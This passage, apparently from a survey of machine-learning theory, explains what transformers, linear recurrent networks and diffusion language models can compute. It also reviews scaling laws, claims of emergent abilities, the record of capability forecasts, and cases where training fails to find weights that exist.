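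But the dot product for cells 999 and 1,000 is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ less than 1, so the network needs about 40 bits of precision to distinguish it from 1. The proof allows this by letting precision grow in proportion to log *n*. It also assumes hard attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that softmax attention with logarithmic precision can simulate Turing machines. Neither result shows that training would find such weights, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out.

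### How many written steps a task takes

Each machine step takes one token, so the length of the chain determines what the model can do. With about log *n* written steps, or 18 for an input of 256,000 tokens, the model still can't compute anything outside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal first proved a weaker limit, and Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu, Denny Zhou and Tengyu Ma tightened it. In their proof, a circuit tries every possible chain at once. Ten tokens that are each 0 or 1 make 1,024 possible chains. For each chain, the circuit checks whether every token is the one the transformer would have written after the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. A larger vocabulary means more chains, but their number is still polynomial in *n*, and the circuit's depth is still constant.

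With about *n* written steps, the model can imitate any machine with a fixed number of states, including one that tracks five cups, a task as hard as any in NC1. With *n*² steps, it can decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. With polynomially many steps, it can do exactly the tasks in P. It can't do more, because an ordinary computer can imitate a transformer on *n* input tokens and *t* written tokens in roughly (*n* + *t*)² operations.

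A working group at the seminar that Barcelo and colleagues report on showed that some of the hardest tasks in P need only √*n* written steps. The group did this by adding filler to the input. Suppose a task takes *k*² steps on *k* tokens, and we append filler until the input has *k*⁴ tokens. The task is essentially as hard as before, but the number of steps is now the square root of the input length. It is still unknown whether (log *n*)² steps, which is 324 for 256,000 tokens, get a transformer beyond TC0.

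These results show how many steps are enough. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved how many are necessary when each head draws only on its single best match. If the chain grows more slowly than the input, it is possible to fix a small share of the input tokens, say 1%, so that the answer is the same whatever the other tokens are. This can happen when the task is to check whether all bits are 1, because a head can look for a 0 and a single 0 settles the answer. Parity depends on every bit, so its chain must grow at least as fast as the input.

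The proof fixes some tokens so that they draw the attention of most heads. Every other vector in the network, and each written token, then depends on only a few of the free tokens. A short chain therefore depends on only a small share of the input, and fixing that share as well fixes the whole chain and the answer.

| Task | Written steps needed (up to a constant factor) | Written steps that are enough |
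|---|---|---|
| Parity of *N* bits | *N* | *N* |
| Product of two *N*-digit binary numbers | *N*, for the middle digit alone | *N* log *N*, for all digits |
| Median of *N* numbers | *N* | *N* |
| Is there a path in a network with *E* links and *V* points? | *E* log *V* | *E* log *V* |

The multiplication method uses the Fourier transform and takes far fewer steps than the school method, which needs about *N*². Amiri and colleagues also trained small transformers to compute the parity of strings of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded when they wrote the parity after every bit or about every third bit, but failed when they wrote it less often.

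These bounds depend heavily on the kind of attention. Chiang and Cholak's softmax construction computes parity with no written steps, so the linear bound can't hold for transformers in general. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic model of attention allows short chains that training can also find. Their bounds are for the worst input of each length, so typical inputs may need fewer steps.

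### Running ordinary algorithms

Simulating a Turing machine is an inefficient way to compute, because the head moves only one cell at a time, while an ordinary computer can go straight to any address. An algorithm that takes *t* steps on an ordinary computer can take about *t*² steps on a Turing machine, so a model simulating the machine may have to write about *t*² tokens.

Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, removed most of this waste. In their construction, the model writes an entry with an address and a value whenever the algorithm stores something. To read an address, an attention head finds the latest entry for it, as it did earlier for the last write to a cell, but without moving there cell by cell. Each step of the algorithm takes about *w* tokens, where *w* is the number of bits in an address, or *w*² if the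 algorithm multiplies or divides. Sorting 1,000 items takes roughly 10,000 steps on an ordinary computer. The same sort could take up to 100 million tokens by way of a Turing machine, but takes about 140,000 with the new construction (leaving out constant factors in both cases). A chain can't do much better, because writing out a 14-bit number with a fixed vocabulary takes a number of tokens proportional to 14.

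This requires the model's vectors to get longer as the input does, so a longer input needs new weights. Li and colleagues keep the vectors at a fixed length in two variants. In one, the model passes a whole vector to its next pass along with the token. In the other, a linear recurrent layer sits below the attention layers. Both variants let the network carry unfinished work from one token to the next. It needs to do this because a vector of fixed length has to store the address as a single number, which the network writes out bit by bit by repeatedly halving it. It is an open question whether a plain transformer with vectors of fixed length can do the same.

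### Blank tokens and repeated layers

Written steps are slow because the model must generate them one at a time. Blank tokens, also called padding, are fixed in advance, so the model can process them all at once. They carry no information, but each one adds a vector at every layer, which the network can use as working space.

Blanks can't take a transformer beyond TC0, since they only make the input longer. In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman asked whether blanks let a transformer compute everything in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that they do in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), if attention averages equally over tied best matches and the number of blanks can be any polynomial in *n*. The earlier way to reach all of TC0 needed vectors that grow with the input, whereas with blanks the same weights work at every length.

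Suppose a network must decide whether more than half of all pairs of positions hold the same token. It uses one blank for each pair, so "hello" needs 25. Each blank divides its own number by 5, and the quotient and remainder give the two positions in its pair. It fetches the tokens at those positions and records a 1 if they match and a 0 otherwise. Each of the five positions matches itself, and the two "l"s match each other in both orders, so seven blanks record a 1. An attention head averages all 25 values and gets 7/25, which is less than half, so the answer is no.

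Complexity theorists proved in 1990 that every task in TC0 can be written as a question built from phrases such as "for all positions", "for some position" and "for most pairs of positions". If the question mentions three positions at a time, the network needs *n*³ blank tokens, which is a billion for a 1,000-token input. The theorem then saves time only if hardware can process a billion tokens in parallel.

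According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), precision and depth still matter once a transformer has enough blanks, but most other design choices hardly do. With a constant number of bits of precision, a padded transformer of fixed depth stays in AC0. If the number of bits grows with *n*, it reaches TC0. Blanks help much less when each head draws on a single best match. Amiri and colleagues proved that a transformer with such heads needs more than polynomially many blanks to compute parity. In their experiments, blanks also helped trained transformers far less than written parities did, even when there were many more blanks than input tokens.

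The network needs more depth to compute functions outside TC0 in one pass. A looped transformer gains depth without new weights by running the same block of layers several times, with more repeats for longer inputs. In the five-cups example, one looped block can do all log₂ *n* rounds of combining neighbouring swaps.

Looping and padding work well together. For example, a transformer can use both to find which points in a 1,000-point graph can reach which others. In each round, it connects point *i* to point *j* if *i* reaches some point *k* that reaches *j*, using one blank token for each combination of three points. Each round doubles the length of the paths it has found, so ten rounds cover all paths of up to 1,024 links, which is enough to give the answer for every pair.

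Merrill and Sabharwal proved in the 2025 paper that a transformer with polynomially many blanks and about log *n* repeats can solve exactly the tasks in TC1, which is like TC0 but allows depth to grow with log *n*. If the number of repeats can be any fixed power of log *n*, the transformer can solve exactly the tasks in NC, the class that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Most specialists believe that NC is smaller than P, so written steps probably let a transformer solve tasks that these repeats and blanks can't.

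A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens runs 60,000 layers one after another. If it instead repeats all its layers 18 times, it runs 1,080, which is much faster.

### Linear recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads the tokens in order and keeps a memory of fixed size, which it updates after each token. Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function in every update. They can track five cups by updating the arrangement after each swap, but they are hard to train in parallel, because the update for token 500 can't start until the one for token 499 is done.

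Linear recurrent networks leave the nonlinear function out of the update and apply it only between layers. The memory after token *t* is

*hₜ* = *Aₜhₜ₋₁* + *bₜ*

where the matrix *Aₜ* and the vector *bₜ* can depend on the token. Without the nonlinear function, the network can combine updates before it applies them. For instance, it can multiply *A₂* by *A₁* and *A₄* by *A₃* at the same time, and then multiply the two results. For 256,000 tokens, this takes 18 rounds. A transformer needs about as many, because adding up 256,000 numbers two at a time also takes 18 rounds.

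What such a network can compute depends on which matrices it allows. S4, an early design, uses the same matrix for every token, so its memory is a sum of inputs multiplied by powers of one matrix, which TC0 circuits can compute. Mamba, a popular later design, lets the matrix depend on the token but requires it to be diagonal, so each memory entry is multiplied by its own number. The order of these multiplications doesn't matter, so the matrices can't keep track of the order of swaps. TC0 circuits can also multiply long lists of numbers, so Mamba stays in TC0 as well.

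Using a full matrix for each token removes the limit. The memory can hold the numbers 1 to 5 for the five cups, and the matrix for each swap exchanges two of them. But a full matrix takes much more computation. For a memory of 4,096 numbers, it has 16.8 million entries, whereas a diagonal matrix has 4,096.

DeltaNet, another linear recurrent design, gets much of the benefit at a low price. Its matrix is *I* − β*kk*ᵀ, where *I* is the matrix that leaves the memory unchanged, *k* is a vector of length 1, β is a number, and *kk*ᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of *k*. The network only has to compute *k* and β for each token. With a memory of two numbers, β = 2 and *k* = (1/√2, −1/√2), this gives:

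```
kkᵀ =  |  1/2  -1/2 |        I - 2kkᵀ =  | 0  1 |
       | -1/2   1/2 |                    | 1  0 |
```

The matrix on the right swaps the two entries of the memory. To compute parity, the network starts with (1, 0) for "even", applies this matrix whenever it reads a 1, and uses β = 0, which leaves the memory unchanged, whenever it reads a 0. For 10110, the memory goes to (0, 1), stays there, goes back to (1, 0), then to (0, 1), and stays there. The result, "odd", is correct.

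The matrix multiplies the difference between the two entries by 1 − β, which is one of its eigenvalues. If β is 2, this factor is −1, so the larger entry becomes the smaller one. If β is between 0 and 1, the factor is positive, so the difference may shrink but the larger entry stays larger. At β = 1.9, the entries do switch, but the difference shrinks to 0.9 of its size each time, and after a hundred 1s it is about 0.00003 of its original size. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues showed that DeltaNet with fixed precision can't compute parity if β has to be between 0 and 1, but can if β may go up to 2, which allows negative eigenvalues.

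The same matrix handles the five cups. To swap the second and fifth, *k* has 1/√2 in the second place, −1/√2 in the fifth, and zeros elsewhere. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, a linear recurrent network can track the cups in one pass, which no transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can do.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear recurrent networks can only do tasks in a class called PNC1. These are tasks that can be solved by checking whether the result of a calculation is positive, where the calculation uses addition, subtraction and multiplication and has a depth proportional to log *n*. With four layers, DeltaNet and RWKV-7, which uses similar matrices, can do the hardest tasks in this class, such as multiplying a long series of three-by-three matrices. PNC1 tasks are only slightly harder to parallelize than NC1 tasks,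 taking about three times as long for 64,000 to a million tokens.

Nonlinear recurrent networks with logarithmic precision can solve even the hardest tasks in L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. The best known parallel methods for these tasks need a depth of about (log *n*)², which is 256 to 400 for inputs of this length, compared with 16 to 20 for log *n*.

Merrill and colleagues then trained small models on two such tasks, with problem sizes up to 100, and tested them on sizes up to 300. One task was to follow links between points. All the designs learned it at the sizes they trained on, but only the nonlinear recurrent network stayed accurate on larger ones. The other task was to multiply three-by-three matrices. RWKV-7, DeltaNet and the nonlinear network did well on it, while the transformer and Mamba did much worse. These results fit the theory, but the models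 were small and the tasks were artificial, chosen because the theory predicts a difference.

### What a fixed-size memory can't hold

A transformer keeps a vector for every token it has read, so its memory grows with the text, while a recurrent network has to fit everything into a fixed-size memory.

If a network with a fixed-size memory reads a phone book of random seven-digit numbers before it is asked for one person's number, it has to store every number, at about 23 bits each. A memory of 4,096 values with 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, enough for about 2,800 phone numbers. With a longer book, the network must get some answers wrong, whatever its weights. More layers add memory, but a long enough book will exceed any fixed size. If the question came first, the network would need to store only one name and one number.

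For the same reason, linear recurrent networks can't copy arbitrarily long texts. They also can't simulate a Turing machine in the way described above, because that requires looking up the last write to a cell, which may be any distance back. In his tutorial, Merrill suggested adding at least one attention layer to make a hybrid model. Li and colleagues' construction that uses a recurrent layer is a hybrid of this kind. Attention looks up the stored values, and the recurrent layer converts them to and from bits.

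### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a block of placeholder or random tokens and turns them into text over several passes, changing many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare two types in *LED*. In masked diffusion, every position starts as a placeholder, and a token stays once the model has filled it in. In uniform diffusion, the model can replace any token any number of times.

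Masked diffusion provably stays in TC0 if the blocks have a constant size and the model takes about log *n* steps, even if it can fill in positions in any order and positions in a block can use later ones. Uniform diffusion can do every task in NC1 with a block of constant size if the model can revise the block polynomially many times. The five-cup example shows why a small block may be enough, because the model needs to keep only the current arrangement and can overwrite it after each swap.

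The two theorems allow very different numbers of steps, so they don't isolate the effect of rewriting. An ordinary transformer that writes polynomially many tokens can decide every problem in P without changing any token it has written. Rewriting saves space, because the text doesn't have to grow with the length of the computation.

Uniform diffusion is also harder to train. In masked diffusion, a fixed schedule determines when positions change, and the model learns only what to put there. In uniform diffusion, the timing depends on the model's predictions, so the model must learn that too. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave a masked model a draft that it can rewrite several times before it fixes any tokens. On eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science, this improved scores over standard masked training by an average of 11.4 points for a model with 7 billion weights and 7.7 points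 for one with 8 billion. Part of the gain may come from the extra computation in the passes over the draft.

### What each design reaches and what it costs

The classes in this table assume precision proportional to log *n*, except that the limit for DeltaNet and RWKV-7 holds at higher precision too.

| Design | What it can compute | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one pass | Only tasks in TC0 | None: it processes all positions at once |
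| About log *n* written steps | Still only tasks in TC0 | One pass per token, with no gain in class |
| About *n* written steps | Some of the hardest tasks in NC1, such as five cups | *n* passes, one after another |
| Polynomially many written steps | Exactly P | Polynomially many passes, one after another |
| Polynomially many blanks | Exactly TC0, with the same weights at every length | Possibly billions of extra tokens, but no extra steps in sequence |
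| Blanks and about log *n* repeats of a block | Exactly TC1 | The same, plus about 18 repeats for 256,000 tokens |
| S4 and Mamba | Only tasks in TC0 | Fixed-size memory, so poor recall |
| DeltaNet and RWKV-7 | The hardest tasks in PNC1, just above NC1 | Fixed-size memory, so poor recall |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | The hardest tasks in L | Poor recall, and much harder to train in parallel |
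| Masked diffusion, constant block, about log *n* steps | Only tasks in TC0 | Several passes per block |
| Uniform diffusion, constant block, polynomially many revisions | At least all of NC1 | Polynomially many passes, and harder training |

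## The view that scale predicts better than theory

One pass of a transformer with logarithmic precision stays within TC0 whether the model has a million weights or a trillion. Membership in TC0 therefore can't help an engineer predict how much better the larger model will be. Researchers who emphasize scale make that prediction by training a series of smaller models, plotting a score against model size and training data, and extending the curve to the model they plan to build.

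The score is usually the loss. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a half, and 2.30 for a tenth, so lower is better. The model's overall loss is the average over a long text.

### Smooth curves over many sizes

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (weights) on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5% at every model size. This is a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The trend held over six orders of magnitude in model size and eight in compute, the number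 of arithmetic operations spent on training. It showed no bend at the upper end, although it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

The shape of the network hardly mattered. A transformer with 6 layers and vectors of 4,288 numbers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, even though the second should be able to do eight times as many steps in a row. Only networks with fewer than two layers, or with extreme proportions, clearly departed from the curve. This is good evidence that depth and width matter little for a transformer trained on web text, but it isn't evidence about other architectures.

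*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the broader argument that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have won in the end, by a large margin. In chess, for example, many researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and were dismayed when massive search on special hardware beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Sutton's explanation is that the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially. A clever design that wins at today's budget may therefore lose a few years later, when more computation is available.

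### Model size and data in one formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put size and data together. They trained over 400 transformers and described the loss with this formula, in which *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because text isn't fully predictable. Many words could follow "she opened the", for example. *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from having only *N* parameters, even with unlimited data. *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from stopping after *D* tokens. Researchers choose the constants *A*, *B*, *E*, α and β to fit the losses they measured, rather than deriving them from theory.

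Scaling laws are easy to fit incorrectly. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points off a published graph and repeated the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas their two other methods gave about 20. Their fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding made the error worse. The refitted constants (*E* = 1.817, *A* = 482, α = 0.348, *B* = 2,085 and β = 0.366) also imply about 20.

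Suppose we have a budget of 6 × 10²³ operations. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, so 6*ND* = 6 × 10²³, and *N* times *D* must be 10²³. A larger model therefore gets fewer tokens. Here are three ways to spend the money:

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss, with *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10 trillion | 0.160 | 0.037 | 2.014 |
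| 74 billion | 1.36 trillion | 0.080 | 0.076 | 1.973 |
| 280 billion | 0.36 trillion | 0.050 | 0.124 | 1.991 |

The middle row is the best possible choice. To find it, we replace *D* with 10²³/*N* and find the *N* that minimizes the loss. At that *N*, α*A*/*N*^α equals β*B*/*D*^β, so 1% more parameters would help as much as 1% fewer tokens would hurt. In the middle row both sides are 0.028. Solving for *N* gives 0.1196 × (10²³)^0.5126, or about 74 billion.

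Google DeepMind had used roughly this much compute to train Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Part of the gain may come from other changes, such as a better training algorithm. Still, the formula predicted a better model before anyone had built it. In the table, a fourfold error in size raises the loss by only 0.018, so small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability.

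The best number of tokens per parameter hardly depends on the compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that it scales as the budget raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β), and α and β are almost equal. With the constants above, ten times the compute lowers the ratio by only 6%. This is why a fixed 20 tokens per parameter is a common rule of thumb.

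Kaplan and colleagues had given very different advice. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights and should shrink as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one learning-rate schedule for all runs, so the losses they recorded for shorter training were too high. Both groups saw smooth curves, but Kaplan and colleagues drew the wrong conclusion from theirs, and it guided model building for two years. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes scaling laws as useful only under controlled experimental conditions. Researchers have to refit the constants when the training recipe or the model design changes, as they have done for hybrid models.

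### Laws for use, reinforcement learning and reasoning time

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that developers deliberately train small models on far more tokens per parameter than this, because small models cost less to run.

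Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extended the formula to include the computation used to run the model. They assume a user who gives the model *k* tries at each question and succeeds if any try is right. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *k* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so one try from a model with 70 billion parameters takes as much computation as ten from a model with 7 billion. If the large model is right 50% of the time and the small one 10% of the time, ten tries from the small model succeed with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

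But this assumes that all questions are equally hard. If the small model has a 20% chance on half of the questions and no chance on the rest, it still averages 10%, but at least one of ten tries succeeds only 45% of the time. Roberts and colleagues also modelled how difficulty varies between questions. They fitted their law to 106 models with at most 901 million parameters, and it recommended much smaller models trained on far more data than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule does. They then trained such models, which did better with the same amount of computation at run time. The result matters most when someone can recognize a right answer among many wrong ones, for example by running a program's tests.

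Training on next-token prediction, or pretraining, is now only the first stage. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, described this stage with an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*R*max − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)ˢ)

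*R* is the share of problems solved after compute *C*, *R*₀ is the share before the stage starts, and *R*max is the ceiling. *M* is the compute needed for half of the gain from *R*₀ to *R*max, and *s* sets how steep the curve is. With *R*₀ = 0.2, *R*max = 0.6, *M* = 2,000 GPU-hours and *s* = 1, the model solves 40% of problems after 2,000 hours, 52% after 8,000 and 58% after 32,000, so the last 24,000 hours add only six points.

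Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. They also found that methods have different ceilings, so one that does better early can do worse later, and they connected this to Sutton's essay. Computing the model's final outputs in 32-bit precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, for a reason unrelated to expressive power. Without this change, the hardware that generates answers and the hardware that updates the weights compute slightly different token probabilities, and this kind of training is very sensitive to the difference.

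Doubling the compute is a short extrapolation. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports tests at 10 to 100 times the compute used for fitting, and argues that no scaling law holds for arbitrary reinforcement learning tasks. The score's ceiling is especially hard to estimate from early data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a formula in which each doubling of the compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the observed scores well, though the S-curve levels off and the other formula never does.

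Pretraining loss still helps predict the results of reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. The loss after pretraining predicted how many puzzles a model would solve after a given amount of reinforcement learning. As the total training budget grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. In a language model trained on mathematical text, longer pretraining was also linked to faster gains during reinforcement learning.

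The laws for reasoning time are looser. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that, during reinforcement learning on programming problems, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of tokens the model wrote before answering. The paper uses this trend to compare training methods early, but calls it a regularity of its own setup, not a universal law. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes shrinking gains from longer reasoning, and cases in which models abandoned a correct answer as they kept reasoning.

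### From smooth loss to sudden abilities

People use language models to perform tasks, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee better performance on every task. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse on four, including college mathematics (32% against 37%) and formal logic. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in task performance.

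In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that on some tasks, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then scores rose sharply. They called such abilities emergent, and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models' results. If they were right, a forecaster could predict the loss exactly and still miss what the next model would be able to do.

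Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from the way researchers score the task. Take a sum with a ten-digit answer. A model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and for simplicity the digits are independent. If the score counts only answers that are right in every digit, the average score is *p*¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Loss per digit | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
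|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90.4% |

Suppose each row describes a larger model than the row above. Accuracy on each digit improves steadily, but on a test of 100 sums the first two models would probably score zero or one, and the fifth about 35. Anyone who had plotted the middle column would have predicted the rise in scores.

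This explains many jumps, but they still matter, because a bank, for example, needs the whole number to be right. Forecasting the last column also requires knowing that the answer has ten digits and that errors in them are independent, and we rarely know such things about real tasks. The quantization model, a theory in which networks learn many separate skills one after another, gives a different explanation of how the average loss can fall smoothly while single skills appear suddenly.

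Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that some jumps come from random variation between training runs, which better scoring doesn't remove. Most scaling curves use one training run per model size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of models at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The models were small transformers trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that did well on the longer numbers and another that mostly failed, with few in between.

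Larger models were in the successful group more often. If the chance of success at four sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the trend is gradual, but a researcher who trains one model per size will see only failures and successes. With the same data and settings, some random seeds gave smooth curves and others gave sudden jumps. The average over all runs rose smoothly, while the most common result jumped.

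Zhao and colleagues tested whether all-or-nothing scoring had produced the two groups by also using a continuous measure, the loss on the worst digit of each answer, and the groups remained. There was also a real threshold, though far below the size at which most runs succeeded. One-layer models of any width added numbers of the training length perfectly but never handled the longer sums.

Zhao and colleagues couldn't afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of an existing model with random weights and continued training it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, 80 runs of a model with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group that scored near zero, which hadn't learned the multiple-choice format, and a group that scored 25% (the score for guessing) or higher. All 80 runs of a model three times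 as large reached about 25% or more. This method is a substitute for independent training runs, and the ability it measures is partly just answering in the right format. Still, the results suggest that a forecast of one ability should be a probability, which a curve fitted to one run per model size can't provide.

### Forecasting particular abilities

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, related benchmark scores directly to pretraining compute, without using the loss. They collected the scores of thousands of publicly available models on six benchmarks, and the compute used to pretrain each model. For each benchmark they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below. The curve marks roughly the best score people achieve with a given amount of compute. At 10²⁴ operations, the curves are at 83% for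 a test of following instructions and 54% for a set of hard mathematics problems.

They then checked whether curves fitted to one period's models still held for models released in the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, newer models repeatedly scored above the curve because people had learned to train better models with the same compute.

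The test was fairly easy. Zhang and colleagues compared old and new models only within the range of compute that both covered, so they tested whether the curve holds over time, not whether it extends to larger models. A flat line that ignored compute missed the 98% target by 3.6 points on average, while the S-curve missed it by 2.2. Knowing the compute improved the predictions, but much of their accuracy came from the best scores changing slowly between periods.

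### How forecasts from trends have fared

Other forecasters extend a benchmark's past scores or judge where they are heading. Their forecasts for 2025 were fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the actual results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the best score was 72.6%. The largest miss was on the Cybench hacking tasks, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

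The forecasts for 2026 underestimated AI progress by much more. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

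| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

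Todd expected faster progress than most, and he traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also treated percentage points as equal steps. Under steady exponential progress, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, but he had treated it as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%.

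Both mistakes come from trusting a trend too little, which favours this view. Todd says he had corrected them by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards. Extending trends also gave a correct forecast that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment. But a benchmark's history reflects a mix of larger models, more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software, so its success as a guide doesn't confirm the formula in *N* and *D*. Unsolved mathematics problems had no trend to extend, and researchers' forecasts for them were wrong by almost three decades.

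### Asymptotic limits and the next model

People who rely on scaling curves object to the first view because a limit on what happens as inputs grow forever gives no information about the next model. They can point out that, by the theorists' own arithmetic, a few dozen layers are enough to track five cups through any input that fits in a typical context window, and that the bound Chen, Peng and Wu proved applies only to inputs far longer than anyone will use. By contrast, the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues predicts that with ten times the budget of the worked example, the best model will have about 240 billion parameters and 4.2 trillion training tokens, and its loss will fall from 1.973 to 1.921.

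The objection is sound where a limit matters only for impractically long inputs. It is weaker for parity under hard attention or constant precision, where a larger model can handle only slightly longer strings. How often trained models reach such limits is an empirical question.

Scaling curves can also hide failures on particular tasks, because the loss is an average. If one token in a million is the answer to a parity question, and a model always guesses, each guess has a loss of 0.69, and the guesses add 0.0000007 to the average loss. The gap between the best model and the oversized model in the worked example was 0.018, about 26,000 times larger. A series of models could therefore fail at parity at every size and stay exactly on the curve. If every model in the series fails equally, the failures add the same amount to the loss at all sizes, so the fit includes that amount in *E*, together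 with the true unpredictability of text.

Forecasts of single abilities don't fill this gap. As *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* points out, most methods need either a family of models trained at several sizes or scores that are already well above the minimum. If every model so far scores zero on a task, the curve is flat at zero whether the next model will solve the task or no transformer ever will.

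## The view that training decides

A model can also keep scoring zero on a task its architecture can do, because training never finds the right weights. Some researchers think that what training finds explains more about models' abilities than provable limits or scale do. A proof about expressive power shows at most that good weights exist. Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training procedure, still has to find them. Many sets of weights may fit the training examples equally well but give different answers on new inputs, so it matters which one gradient descent reaches.

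### Tasks that fit the architecture but defeat training

Long multiplication is the clearest case. Multiplying two long numbers is in TC0, so the theory of limits gives no reason to expect trouble with short ones. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four heads on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, requiring it to answer without writing any steps first. It got about 1% of the answers fully right, even on its training examples. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

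Bai and colleagues then trained the two-layer design on the same task with a different schedule. At first, the training examples included the written-out partial products. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight of the partial-product tokens, until only the question and the answer were left. This model got every test question right. Weights that solve the task therefore exist for a network of this size, but ordinary training does not find them.

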